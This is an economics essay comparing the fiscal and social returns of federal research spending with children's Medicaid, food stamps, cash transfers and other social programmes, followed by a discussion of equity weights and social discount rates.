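| Policy | Benefit to recipients per $1 spent | Net cost per $1 spent | MVPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health cover for children | $6.10 | −$0.78 | Infinite |
| Preschool and school education | $4.82 | −$0.21 | Infinite |
| Introduction of Medicare | $2.00 | $1.23 | 1.63 |
| Introduction of food stamps | $1.09 | $1.05 | 1.04 |
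| Disability insurance | $1.00 | $1.18 | 0.85 |
| Housing vouchers | $0.91 | $1.19 | 0.77 |
| Supplemental Security Income | $1.00 | $1.33 | 0.75 |
| Cash transfers and tax credits | $0.86 | $1.16 | 0.74 |
| Unemployment insurance | $1.20 | $1.95 | 0.61 |
| Job training | $0.36 | $0.83 | 0.44 |

Each dollar spent on four large expansions of children's health cover eventually brought the government $1.78, and three of the four repaid their whole cost. Children who benefited later earned more or needed less medical care, while adults who received benefits often worked less and paid less tax. Some programmes for young people also had low returns. Job Corps, which gives vocational training to disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24, barely raised their earnings, so it provided only 15 cents of benefit per dollar of net government cost (an MVPF of 0.15).

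Helping parents can also benefit their children. In an experiment called Moving to Opportunity, families in poor public housing received vouchers and counselling to help them move to better neighbourhoods. The parents earned no more, but children who were young when they moved earned more as adults. The gain was large enough for the programme to repay its cost, though this estimate is very uncertain. Children who moved as teenagers gained nothing or lost slightly.

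The results depend heavily on which studies are available. For Head Start, the federal preschool programme for poor children, Hendren and Sprung-Keyser report an infinite MVPF from one set of estimates, 2.41 from a randomised trial and 0.72 from another method. Their average for children's education includes only the infinite value. Some of their other high values are for university places, which few people would count as social spending.

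Journals may also prefer striking results. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser estimate that studies of children's programmes are 3.7 times as likely to be published if they find a clear benefit than if they find no clear effect. Studies of adult programmes are about 11 times as likely to be published if they find clear harm, such as people working less. The gap between children's and adult programmes hardly changed when Hendren and Sprung-Keyser corrected for both biases, used a discount rate of 7 or 10 percent, or assumed that earnings stop growing with age.

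### Health cover for poor children

Between 1979 and 1992, states extended Medicaid to more pregnant women and infants, at different times. *The Long-Term Effects of Early Life Medicaid Coverage* (Miller and Wherry, 2019) used these differences in timing to study the children as adults. Those whose mothers gained coverage had less chronic illness and were more likely to finish high school. According to slides on the study from the Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2025), lower hospital costs offset 26 percent of the cost of the prenatal coverage.

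Hendren and Sprung-Keyser calculate that covering one more mother cost the government $3,473. The government also lost $564 in tax because some mothers worked less, and it spent $371 more on college places for the children. It then saved $1,398 on health care and collected $10,024 in extra tax, for a net gain of $7,014. About 60 percent of that extra tax is a forecast for ages 37 to 65. Even without the forecast, the expansion had just repaid its cost by the time the children were 36, but this depends on Miller and Wherry's estimate that the children earned 11.6 percent more. If coverage had improved the children's health but not their earnings, it would have cost the government a net $3,000 or so per mother.

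Brown, Kowalski and Lurie (2019), in *Long-Term Impacts of Childhood Medicaid Expansions on Outcomes in Adulthood*, used tax records instead of forecasts to follow 10 million Americans born between 1981 and 1984, whose eligibility for Medicaid as children could depend on the state and even the month of birth. For each extra year of eligibility, the children were more likely to go to college and paid $533 more in federal tax by age 28, after tax credits. There were also two fewer deaths per 10,000 people between the ages of 19 and 28. Women earned more, but the results for men were too imprecise to show whether they did. By age 28, the extra tax, discounted at 3 percent, had repaid 58 cents of each dollar spent on Medicaid, with most of the children's working lives still to come.

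Two of their checks give reason for caution. When they compared siblings who had been eligible for different lengths of time, the gains shrank and were no longer statistically significant, although few siblings differed much in eligibility. Taxes also rose by $656 per year of eligibility among children whose families earned more than five times the poverty line when the children were teenagers. Some of those families may have been poorer earlier, and so eligible, but the result could also mean that something else was improving in the states that expanded Medicaid fastest. The gain was much larger, $1,779, for children whose families earned less than twice the poverty line, as we would expect if Medicaid caused a good part of it.

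The longest follow-up begins with Medicaid's introduction between 1966 and 1970. The programme automatically covered families on cash welfare, who were more common in some states than in others. Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *The Long-Run Effects of Childhood Insurance Coverage*, compared people born at different times in these states and found that those with early cover were less likely to die or become disabled, and more likely to work, up to 50 years later. Medicaid saved the government more than its original cost. In an earlier draft, Goodman-Bacon (2016) estimated the government's return at 2 to 7 percent a year, mostly from lower cash benefits. People lived longer and healthier lives, but their total income stayed the same because wages replaced disability payments.

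These studies use different expansions and different data, and all find lasting benefits. The Congressional Budget Office has also projected that children's Medicaid will recover a good part of its cost. The next dollar may earn less, because the vast majority of American children now have some health cover. Children added by the expansions that Brown and colleagues studied cost about $1,005 a year to cover, compared with $623 for the average child already enrolled. The evidence is perhaps most useful to a government considering a cut to children's cover, since it implies that the cut would save less than the budget shows.

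### Food stamps before the age of five

Food stamps, now called SNAP, reached American counties one by one between 1961 and 1975, so one child could grow up with access to them while another born in the same state and year did not. In *Is the Social Safety Net a Long-Term Investment?*, Bailey, Hoynes and colleagues matched 17.5 million adults to their counties of birth and compared those who had access to food stamps from conception to age five with those who did not.

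Bailey and colleagues could not see which families received food stamps, so they divided the average effects by 16 percent, the share of young children in the programme. They estimate that children who received food stamps throughout early childhood later earned about 7 percent more, had a quarter of a year more schooling and lived more than a year longer. Access after the age of five made little difference, except that fewer nonwhite men went to prison. The Guatemalan study of protein drinks also found that nutrition mattered most in the first years of life.

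Bailey and colleagues calculate an MVPF of about 62 for food stamps, while Hendren and Sprung-Keyser give 1.04. Nearly all the difference comes from the value of longer life. Bailey and colleagues multiply 1.2 extra years of life by $232,000 a year, a figure derived from the value American regulators place on a life saved. The result is $278,400 for each child, or about $61 for every dollar of the $4,595 the child received in food stamps. The only other benefits are 80 cents per dollar for the food stamps themselves and 45 cents for the child's higher earnings after tax. The net cost per dollar spent is almost exactly $1, because savings on prisons and extra tax from the children cancel out the tax lost when parents worked less.

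Most of those extra years would come in old age, but the calculation doesn't discount them. If they came 60 years later on average, a 3 percent discount rate would reduce the $61 to about $10. An extra year of life from less than $5,000 of food aid in early childhood would also be surprising, since most medical treatments cost far more for the same gain. The $61 figure applies only to food stamps for young children, and Hendren and Sprung-Keyser estimate that 35 percent of benefits go to families with a child under six. An extra dollar spent across the whole programme would return less, though probably still more than its cost if early nutrition has even part of the effect that Bailey and colleagues found.

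### Trials of cash payments

The Baby's First Years trial has since tested directly whether money helps small children. In 2018 and 2019, it recruited 1,000 poor mothers in four American cities soon after they gave birth. It gave 400 of them, chosen at random, $333 a month and the other 600 $20 a month. At age one, babies in the first group seemed to show more of the fast brain activity that scientists associate with learning, a result that made headlines in 2022.

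By age four, the difference had faded. Children whose mothers received $333 did no better on tests of language and self-control, and had about as many behavioural problems. *The impact of a monthly unconditional cash transfer on child brain activity*, by Troller-Renfree, Costanzo and colleagues, covers brain measurements after four years of payments, and the trial's main results at that age showed no clear difference there either. Oster writes in *Does Giving Families Money Improve Child Outcomes?* that the findings surprised the researchers. The larger payments did lead families to spend more time and money on their children, according to a March 2025 brief listed in Baby's First Years' *Publications*. The trial's *Statistical Analysis Plans for Phase 1 and Phase 2* (2026) cover further tests at ages six and eight.

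Trials with adults have also been disappointing as investments. Starting in 2020, the nonprofit OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. Those who received $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours less a week and earned about $1,500 less a year than the others. At first they were less stressed and had less difficulty affording food, but these improvements faded, and their physical health was no better. In a trial in Denver, a little under half of the homeless people who received $1,000 a month had their own home after ten months, about the same share as those who received $50 a month.

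These results matter less if the purpose of cash is relief. If taxes would have taken 20 percent of the lost earnings, the OpenResearch payments cost the government about $12,300 a year per recipient and gave each recipient $12,000, an MVPF of nearly 1. Recipients used part of the money to work less, presumably because they wanted to. But the trials provide little evidence that cash pays for itself.

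Supporters of cash point to a larger body of evidence. Economic Security Project's *The Case for Cash Remains Strong* (2025) describes Baby's First Years as one of more than 160 American pilots over the past decade, although many are small and some have no randomly chosen comparison group. Evidence from other countries is mixed. The UK government's *Costs of child poverty* reviewed 13 studies of young children and found that higher family income improved thinking and language in 5 of the 12 studies that measured them, and social and emotional development in 2 of 8. *The impact of cash transfers in the first 1000 days*, Stewart's review for the Scottish Parliament, found that cash for mothers during pregnancy and soon after birth can improve children's health. In rural Kenya, a large randomised study published in 2025 found that one-off payments of about $1,000 to poor households roughly halved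 infant deaths.

### Why old programmes and new trials may differ

One explanation is that Baby's First Years was too small to detect effects like those in the food stamp study. That study found a gain in education and skills of 6 percent of a standard deviation, or about one point on an IQ scale. A trial with 1,000 children can reliably detect only gains of about three points or more. The Baby's First Years payments could therefore have worked as well as food stamps without the trial showing it, though they probably did not have a large effect.

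Poor children's families also get more help today than in the early 1960s, when a family without money for food could get little help in many counties. The mothers in Baby's First Years could usually claim SNAP, Medicaid and food aid for infants, and both groups also received large government payments during the pandemic. An additional $333 a month may do less for families who already have this support than the first help a family gets. This would also explain the results in Kenya, where the payments were very large compared with what people earned.

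CLASP (2025), an American anti-poverty group, argues that $333 was too little, since a mother with three children got no more than a mother with one and the sum did not rise with prices. That may be so, but the OpenResearch payments were three times as large and also had few lasting effects. What the money buys may matter more than the amount. Medicaid pays for treatment that families might otherwise go without, while they spend cash on whatever is most pressing.

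The gains may take longer to appear. Some preschool programmes raised adult earnings even though the children's early lead in test scores had disappeared, and earnings can't be measured at age four. But the older studies could also be wrong. States and counties were introducing other programmes at the same time, and economists can only partly separate their effects. Earlier randomised trials of cash were also discouraging. Between 1968 and 1982, the American government tested a negative income tax, which paid families whose income fell below a set level. Parents worked less and their children later earned less. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser estimate its MVPF at about zero, with a wide margin of error.

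On balance, the evidence of high long-run returns is good for children's health cover, promising for food aid in the first years of life, and weak for cash to American families. A government looking for returns should probably expand children's health cover before cash aid to families.

### Lost Einsteins

Helping poor children could also raise the return on research if more of them became inventors. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and three colleagues linked patents to the tax records of 1.2 million inventors. About eight in 1,000 children from the richest 1 percent of families grew up to hold a patent, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 from the poorer half. The United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from less well-off families invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth of families.

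Ability seems to explain only part of the gap in invention rates between rich and poor children. Using school records from New York City, Bell and colleagues found that maths scores at about age eight accounted for less than a third of it. Children who moved to an area with many inventors were also more likely to become inventors, usually in the fields that were strong there. Girls were more likely to invent in a particular field if women in the area already did so, but having more male inventors nearby made no difference.

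Because scientists are in short supply, part of any extra research money goes to higher pay. If talented people lack training, providing it would ease that shortage, and the same money would buy more research.

However, Bell and colleagues did not test a welfare programme, and their findings support mentoring and internships more than food aid or cash. Even if a programme for 1,000 children from the poorer half of families closed the whole gap with the richest 1 percent, it would produce only seven or eight more inventors. Those few could matter a lot if one of them made an important discovery, but the small number is a reason to concentrate on children who are already good at maths and science. In Finland, children of rich parents are also much more likely to become inventors than children of poor parents, despite a generous welfare state and free universities. Philippe Aghion and colleagues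 found that parents' education explained much of this gap. Lost Einsteins are therefore a good reason to fund some services for poor children, but only a weak reason to increase social spending in general.

### Spending on old and disabled people

The high returns apply to a small part of social spending. About three-quarters of what the federal government spends on pensions, health cover and food aid goes to Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve old or disabled people. An 80-year-old who gets a new hip will rarely go back to work and pay more tax. The reasons for this spending are that people need it and that it insures everyone else in case they come to need it.

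Insurance is valuable even when it doesn't raise anyone's earnings. Workers cannot know whether a stroke will end their careers at 45 or whether they will live to 95, and nobody can buy insurance before birth against being born disabled. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser estimate that recipients value each dollar of unemployment benefit at about $1.20, because it arrives when they are short of money. They assume that recipients value each dollar of disability insurance and Supplemental Security Income at $1, which may be too low for someone with no other income.

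Ranking programmes by MVPF alone would lead to conclusions few people would accept. In Hendren and Sprung-Keyser's results, tax cuts for the highest earners have an average MVPF of about 3, partly because some of the cuts encouraged people to earn or report more income. Benefits for disabled young people have an MVPF of about 0.76. Chicago Policy Review's *When Public Spending on Social Policies is Fiscally Responsible* points out that the higher MVPF doesn't oblige a government to choose the tax cuts. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser agree that a policy with a low MVPF can still be worth having if people care enough about those it helps.

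## The two kinds of spending on one scale

Studies of research mostly report extra output per dollar, while studies of social programmes mostly report the MVPF, so their results are hard to compare. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has modelled one policy of each kind using similar methods. The July 2026 paper by Campbell and colleagues covers civil research, and *Exploring the Effects of Medicaid During Childhood on the Economy* (Ash, Carrington and colleagues, 2023) covers health cover for poor children. Both estimate how much a dollar of spending adds to GDP and how much of that gain returns to the federal budget.

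Neither paper covers a whole budget. The 2026 paper leaves out defence research, as did CBO (2025), a preliminary version of the research analysis. Children's Medicaid has some of the best evidence of any social programme, so a good result for it is weak evidence about pensions.

### Two ways to model research

Campbell and colleagues suppose that Congress gives civil research agencies an extra $30 billion a year, about a third of what they spend now, from 2027 to 2036. They estimate the effects up to 2056 by two methods.

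The capital-stock method measures only how much the money adds to the stock of knowledge, regardless of what it buys. Campbell and colleagues, relying mainly on Fieldhouse and Mertens, estimate that the productivity gains build up for about 15 years after agencies spend the money and fade over the next 15. They estimate that the gain peaks in 2047, with productivity 0.4 percent above its expected path.

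The result depends on how quickly knowledge goes out of date. The official rate of 16 percent a year describes how fast research stops earning profits for its owner. An idea that rivals have copied may earn its owner nothing and still be useful to everyone else. Campbell and colleagues therefore measured how quickly inventors stop citing older patents. Their four versions of the calculation gave rates between about 4 and 12 percent, and they used the average, 7 percent. Two months earlier, a conference presentation by Campbell, Nelson and colleagues (2026), *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federal Investment in Research and Development*, had used 5 percent. Knowledge loses half its value in about 14 years at 5 percent, 10 years at 7 percent and 4 years at 16 percent.

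The other method counts researchers. It treats spending on equipment and buildings like any other capital investment. The money for staff draws people into research from other jobs, and some years later it produces more doctorates. Campbell and colleagues base their estimate of what each researcher adds to productivity on a study of inventors who moved between countries. They reduce the study's figures because most researchers never patent anything and immigrant inventors tend to be unusually productive. The extra research jobs last only as long as the funding, but the training has a permanent effect.

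If Congress pays for the research by cutting other purchases, each dollar adds $5.41 to GDP by the capital-stock method and $2.24 by the researcher-count method, in present value over 30 years. The law requires CBO to give Congress a single figure, and the office currently weights the two methods equally, for an average of $3.82. If Congress borrows the money, the average falls to $3.57, because government borrowing displaces some private investment. The gap between the two methods' estimates is a better guide to the uncertainty than the gap between the two averages.

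Conversable Economist's *How Much Does Federal R&D Pay Off* (2026) compares $30 billion in extra research spending, about 0.1 percent of American GDP, with the resulting gain in GDP, which is also about 0.1 percent after ten years. The spending then stops, but the benefits continue for at least another twenty years.

### One more year of Medicaid

Ash and colleagues model a law Congress had recently passed that requires states to keep children on Medicaid for 12 months at a time, even if their family's income rises. One more year of coverage costs the federal government about $1,700 per child.

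Ash and colleagues estimate Medicaid's effect on children's adult earnings by combining two figures. Studies that followed children from earlier Medicaid expansions imply that each year of eligibility raised their later earnings by about 1.5 percent. Adding up Medicaid's separate effects on health and schooling gives only about 0.5 percent. Ash and colleagues average the two and halve the result to about 0.5 percent, mainly because children on Medicaid today are healthier and less poor than those in the studies and have more options for other insurance.

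The gain is larger for younger and poorer children. It is 0.62 percent for children aged 1 to 11 from the poorest fifth of families, and 0.05 percent for teenagers from families near the middle of the income range. About three-quarters of the children in the model come from the poorest fifth.

Someone who would have earned $50,000 a year therefore earns another $250. If higher taxes and lower benefits take 40 percent of that, the government gains $100 a year for as long as the person works. Better workers also make capital more productive, and the model includes that gain, although it goes to investors rather than to the children.

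Most of these gains are decades away, so Ash and colleagues discount them using two sets of rates. Treasury rates are what the government pays to borrow, and CBO expects them to fall from 4.4 to 3.7 percent over 30 years. Fair-value rates rise from 4.7 to 7.3 percent over the same period because they include a charge for risk. CBO (2023) explains that Treasury rates are more useful for predicting federal debt, while fair-value rates help compare policies with different risks. A dollar that arrives in 30 years is worth 2.8 times as much today at Treasury rates as at fair-value rates.

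### The results side by side

The table shows the return on each dollar of spending if Congress pays for it by cutting other non-investment purchases, meaning goods and services the government buys for current use.

| Per $1 spent | Civil research | Children's Medicaid, fair-value rates | Children's Medicaid, Treasury rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in GDP | $3.82 | $2.20 | $8.80 |
| Gain to the budget before interest | 37 cents | 49 cents | $1.97 |
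| Effect on the budget after interest | 11 cents worse | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Last year counted | 2056 | 2098 | 2098 |
| Discount rate on the gains | 7% | 4.7%, rising to 7.3% | 4.4%, falling to 3.7% |

The fair-value column is the closer match for research. On those figures, research adds more to GDP, while Medicaid returns slightly more to the budget. Moving a dollar from children's Medicaid to civil research would raise GDP by about $1.60, but it would cost the budget 12 cents before interest, and the child would lose the health care that dollar paid for.

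Neither lead is secure. By the researcher-count method, research adds $2.24 to GDP, almost exactly as much as Medicaid. If Ash and colleagues had not halved their estimate of the earnings gain, Medicaid would add about $4.40 to GDP and return 98 cents to the budget, ahead of research on both measures. Their reasons for reducing the estimate are good, but nobody has measured whether half is the right reduction.

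Gullo and colleagues note that when CBO modelled infrastructure paid for in this way, it implicitly assumed that the purchases Congress cut would have done nothing for the economy. The same assumption makes both research and Medicaid look better than they would if the money came from schools or road repairs.

### Why the comparison is only rough

The longer period favours Medicaid. A child who is eight today will be 38 at the end of a 30-year period, with most of a career still to come. At Treasury rates, the extra cover takes 38 years to repay its cost, and at fair-value rates it never does. Some research gains also arrive after 2056, but discounted at 7 percent, each dollar of those gains would be worth less than 13 cents today.

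Campbell and colleagues do not report results for research at Treasury rates, so no research figure is directly comparable to the $1.97 for Medicaid. If the typical gain from research arrives after 20 years, discounting it at 4 percent instead of 7 would make it worth about three-quarters more. That would raise the 37 cents to roughly 65 cents, still well below $1.97.

The government also recovers a larger share of the extra GDP in the Medicaid model, over 20 percent compared with only about 10 percent in the research model. Part of the difference is real, since low earners lose benefits as their wages rise. But the research model also counts the extra Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid spending that comes with higher GDP and wages. The Medicaid model by Ash and colleagues stops at age 65, so it counts workers' extra payroll taxes but not their larger pensions. Without those taxes, Medicaid's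 49 cents would fall to about 40 cents, nearly the same as for research.

Only the paper on research spending estimates interest costs when cuts elsewhere pay for the programme. Faster growth tends to push up interest rates, so the government pays more on its existing debt as it refinances. The extra interest turns a gain of 37 cents per dollar into a loss of 11 cents. The higher earnings that result from Medicaid might have a similar but smaller effect, which Ash and colleagues leave out.

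Neither paper puts a price on better health. Roll Call's *CBO finds health agency cuts would result in fewer new drugs* (2025) reports another CBO estimate that cutting the NIH's preclinical research by 10 percent would mean about 30 fewer new drugs over 30 years. GDP includes the sales of those drugs, but not the value to patients of living longer. The Medicaid figures likewise omit the value of treating a child's asthma, except where treatment later raises earnings. Clancy would double the return on research to allow for such benefits, but doing that for research and not for health care would be unfair.

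The Medicaid figures are also older. They are based on projections from May 2022, three years before Congress passed large cuts to the programme. KFF's *How Has Projected Medicaid Spending and Enrollment Changed* (2026) describes how CBO has since revised its projections.

### Whether research pays for itself

Some advocates argue that research costs taxpayers nothing in the long run, because the growth it creates brings in enough extra tax to cover the spending. Clancy quotes a 2024 draft in which Fieldhouse and Mertens described civil research as eventually "self-financing" for the federal government.

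Clancy also gives a simple way to check this. Federal taxes have averaged about 17 percent of GDP, so a dollar of research must add about $5.90 to GDP to repay itself in tax revenue. He estimates that the next dollar would add roughly $2 to $5, which would return between 34 and 87 cents. CBO's average of $3.82 also falls short, while Fieldhouse and Mertens's later estimate of $7.43 would return $1.26. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much research adds to GDP.

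Clancy argues the other side by extending Dyèvre's result for listed companies to the whole economy. On that basis, a CBO budgeting tool implies that an extra $2 billion of research would reduce the deficit by $7 billion over ten years. CBO's own research model gives a far smaller budget gain, only about 4 cents per dollar before interest in the first ten years, when cuts elsewhere pay for the research.

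ITIF's *Twenty Percent Cut to Federal R&D Would Cost the US Economy* (2025), from a think tank that argues for more research funding, estimates that such a cut would save $620 billion over ten years but lose almost $250 billion in tax revenue. The loss is about 40 cents per dollar saved, ten times CBO's figure for the same length of time. Even so, the government would keep most of the savings, at least for the first decade.

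Advocates sometimes compare the cost of research with the output it creates, which makes it easier to conclude that research pays for itself. Fieldhouse and Mertens, for example, point out that the peak-year gain of over $40 billion from fully funding the CHIPS and Science Act's research would exceed its full extra cost of about $33 billion. But the government would collect only about $7 billion of that gain in tax. Even if revenue stayed at that peak, the government would need nearly five years to recover the $33 billion, before counting interest.

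Research spending faces its hardest test when the government borrows to fund it, and on Campbell and colleagues' figures it falls far short of paying for itself. They estimate that each dollar borrowed for research raises deficits by 65 cents before interest, so the government recovers about 35 cents. With interest included, deficits rise by $2.32 in present value over 30 years.

However, the cost of borrowing accounts for $2.21 of the $2.32, since deficits rise by only 11 cents when Congress funds the same research by cutting other purchases. Children's Medicaid also adds to deficits when it is funded by borrowing. Ash and colleagues estimate that its long-term gains would offset 44 percent of the cost of borrowing at Treasury rates, or 29 percent at fair-value rates. Deficits would therefore rise by about $2.50 or $1.20 per dollar.

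Before interest, then, a dollar of research costs the government roughly 65 cents. That is useful for Congress to know, but it doesn't justify treating research as free.

### A rough MVPF for research

The MVPF would be a better common measure than GDP, because it divides what people gain by the net cost to the government. But nobody appears to have published one for research grants. The 133 policies that Hendren and Sprung-Keyser studied include university places and job training, but not grants to scientists.

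CBO's figures allow a crude estimate. If a dollar of research adds $3.82 to GDP and the budget recovers 37 cents, other people keep $3.45 and the net cost is 63 cents:

*($3.82 − $0.37) ÷ ($1.00 − $0.37) ≈ 5.5*

For each $1 spent on children's Medicaid, at fair-value rates, people keep about $1.70 of the extra GDP, and the family also receives health care. If the family values that care at its $1 cost, the total benefit is $2.70. The net cost is 51 cents, so the MVPF is about 5.3. At Treasury rates the MVPF would be infinite, because the programme more than repays its cost before interest.

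The near tie between 5.5 and 5.3 is partly coincidence. Families may value Medicaid at less than it costs, since hospitals would treat some of the children anyway, and without the value of the care its MVPF would be 3.3. GDP also overstates what people gain from research, because some of the increase comes from people working longer hours or firms investing more, and both have costs. Still, the calculation does not support the idea that research is far better than the best social programmes. Cash payments to adults, with an MVPF of about 1 or less, do look much worse than research if one ignores who receives the money.

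### Counting a poor person's dollar for more

An equity weight is a multiplier that counts a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person. A common formula is

*equity weight = (average income ÷ person's income)^e*

where *e* sets how quickly money loses value as people get richer. When *e* is 1, a dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income. A person on average income has a weight of 1, and a person on a quarter of the average has a weight of 4.

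Suppose *e* is 1 and a country has two people, one earning $20,000 and the other $180,000. Average income is $100,000, so their weights are 5 and about 0.56. If research produces $100 and they share it in proportion to their incomes, the poorer one gets $10 and the richer one $90. Each share is worth $50 after weighting, for a total of $100. So when *e* is 1 and everyone's income rises by the same percentage, the weights leave the total unchanged.

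The $3.82 from a dollar of research therefore still counts as $3.82 if people share it in proportion to income. A dollar of cash counts for the same amount if it goes to someone with about 26 percent of the average income, since 1 ÷ 0.26 is roughly 3.8. A dollar of cash does more good than a dollar of research if the recipient is poorer than that, and less if the recipient is richer.

American households have an average income of roughly $120,000 before tax, so the break-even income is about $31,000. Most households on food aid have less than that. A retired couple with an income of $70,000 has a weight of only about 1.7, so by this measure a dollar of research does more than twice as much good as a dollar added to their pension. The case for funding research from better-off retirees' pensions is therefore much stronger under equity weights than the case for funding it from food aid.

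The break-even point is very sensitive to the assumptions. In the rows where *e* is not 1, the table treats all the gains from research as going to people on average income.

| Assumption | Cash does more good below this share of average income |
|---|---|
| Main case: $3.82 and *e* = 1 | 26% |
| Researcher-count method, $2.24 | 45% |
| Capital-stock method, $5.41 | 18% |
| Counting the tax that research brings back | 18% |
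| Doubling the $3.82 to allow for health | 13% |
| *e* = 0.5 | 7% |
| *e* = 1.3 | 36% |
| *e* = 2 | 51% |

The value of *e* matters as much as anything economists have measured about research. The British Treasury used 1.3 in its 2022 guidance on judging public spending, but evidence alone can't determine the value, which also depends on how much people care about inequality.

The result also depends on who gains from research. In the two-person country, a $100 gain is worth only $56 after weighting if the richer person gets all of it, but $278 if the two people split it equally. With a return of $3.82, the break-even point would be 47 percent of average income in the first case and 9 percent in the second. New products that mainly suit well-off shoppers are closer to the first case, and a vaccine that everyone receives is closer to the second. Innovation Growth Lab reports that firms and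 workers often share the profits from patents unevenly, so assuming that everyone gains by the same percentage may be too optimistic.

Children's Medicaid does better than cash in this comparison because it helps poor families and also raises the children's later earnings. For a family on a fifth of average income, $1 of health care counts as $5 if the family values it at cost. That is more than the $3.82 from research, even without counting the child's extra earnings.

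All these weights depend on how a person's income compares with the average in their own time. Someone who gains from research in 2050 will probably be richer than a person in the same relative position today, and accounting for that would reduce the weight on the research gains.

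## How much benefits to future people should count

Economists apply a discount rate to future benefits because people will probably be richer in future. Some also give future wellbeing less weight simply because it comes later, which many philosophers reject, and some take the whole rate from financial markets. The choice between two well-known rates changes the value of a benefit a century away about fifty-fold.

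### The Ramsey rule

Suppose a government takes $1 from people this year and repays them next year. The repayment that makes up for their loss depends on how much richer they will be by then, and on whether next year's wellbeing counts for less than this year's. The Ramsey rule combines the two:

*r = δ + e × g*

Here *r* is the discount rate, *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and *δ* is pure time preference, the part of the rate that counts future wellbeing for less only because it comes later. *e* is the same number as in the equity weights, where it sets how quickly money loses value as people get richer. Economists named the rule after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who worked out the theory behind it in 1928.

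The rule follows from the idea behind equity weights, that the value of one more dollar is proportional to 1 ÷ consumption^*e*. If consumption grows by *g*, a dollar next year does 1 ÷ (1 + *g*)^*e* as much good as a dollar this year. Dividing that by 1 + *δ* accounts for pure time preference. A fair repayment is therefore (1 + *δ*) × (1 + *g*)^*e* dollars, which is approximately 1 + *δ* + *e* × *g* when the percentages are small.

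At 2 percent growth, consumption doubles in 35 years. Leaving pure time preference aside, a dollar in 2061 counts for half as much as a dollar today if *e* is 1, and a quarter as much if *e* is 2. The same fractions apply today to a dollar given to someone who consumes twice as much as another person.

### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over discount rates concerned climate change. Nicholas Stern, who led a review for the British government in 2006, wanted deep cuts in emissions soon. William Nordhaus, who criticised the review the following year, preferred modest cuts that would tighten over time. Much of their disagreement came from the different rates they used.

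| | Pure time preference (*δ*) | *e* | Growth (*g*) | Discount rate | Value today of $1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2.0% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

Most of the gap between the two rates comes from how fast Stern and Nordhaus expected consumption to grow and how much less they thought a dollar was worth to a richer person. Pure time preference accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 points, although people often describe the dispute as being about whether future people matter as much as we do. If Nordhaus had accepted Stern's 0.1 percent for pure time preference and kept his other numbers, his rate would have been 4.1 percent and the $1 million would have been worth $18,000, still less than a tenth of Stern's figure.

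### Whether later wellbeing should count for less

Ramsey thought that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible" and came from "weakness of the imagination". Parfit agreed, and in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he imagined someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. He thought the delay makes the injury no less bad, just as physical distance would not.

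In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Cowen and Parfit argued against giving benefits less weight just because they come later. They asked readers to imagine learning, at 21, that they would soon die of cancer because Cleopatra had once wanted an extra helping of dessert. If later deaths were discounted by 1 percent a year for timing alone, one death in Cleopatra's time would count as much as more than 700 million deaths today.

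The philosopher John Broome's *Counting the Cost of Global Warming* (1992) distinguishes discounting goods from discounting wellbeing. A sack of rice in 2100 may be worth less than one today because people will have more to eat, but it doesn't follow that a hungry person in 2100 matters less than a hungry person now. This distinction resolves part of the disagreement, because an economist can discount future money on the grounds that people will be richer and still reject pure time preference, which gives wellbeing less weight just because it comes later.

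Almost everyone accepts discounting future benefits slightly for the risk of extinction, since a benefit is worth nothing if nobody is alive to receive it. Stern's 0.1 percent a year was an allowance of this kind, and implies about a 90 percent chance that humanity survives the next century. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, or just under 0.2 percent a year. Both figures are far below Nordhaus's 1.5 percent, which would imply a 78 percent chance of extinction within a century if it reflected only that risk.

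Arrow, who had argued that firms do too little research, defended a positive rate of pure time preference on different grounds in *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1999). He accepted that an impartial observer would treat all generations alike, but thought morality allows people to favour themselves and those close to them, as parents favour their own children. He suggested a rate of about 1 percent.

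Cowen and Parfit had already answered this argument. Special ties may justify favouring our children over strangers, but they do not keep weakening at a fixed rate forever. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, people alive in 2326 count for half as much as people alive in 2256, although we have no closer tie to one group than to the other. A government could more reasonably give some extra weight to people alive now and then treat all later generations equally. That would still strengthen the case for food aid over research, since the people who need food aid are alive now.

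In the 1960s, the economist Tjalling Koopmans raised the more technical worry that a zero rate could require almost unlimited sacrifice. Suppose that giving up $1 today produces one cent a year forever and that people never get richer. With no pure time preference, the endless stream of cents outweighs any sum we give up, so each generation should save until it is nearly destitute.

Growth and the risk of extinction both weaken this argument. If consumption grows by 1.5 percent a year and *e* is 1, the stream of cents is worth only about 67 cents today, so no one has to make the sacrifice. If consumption doesn't grow but humanity faces Stern's 0.1 percent risk of extinction a year, the stream is worth about $10, which is finite but would still require a large sacrifice from people today.

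Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist, showed how much Stern's own numbers could demand. If investment always earns 4 percent and is the only source of growth, the Ramsey rule requires people to save this share of their income:

*saving = (return − δ) ÷ (e × return)*

With Stern's values, that is (4 − 0.1) ÷ 4, or 97.5 percent. Dasgupta blamed the low *e* more than the low *δ*. Raising *e* to 2 cuts the figure to about 49 percent without making anyone's wellbeing count for less. The starting assumption is also extreme, because returns usually fall as a country accumulates capital, and technology improves for reasons other than saving. In a standard growth model that has both features and in which capital earns a third of income, Stern's values imply saving roughly a third of income, including the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, while Americans save a little under a fifth.

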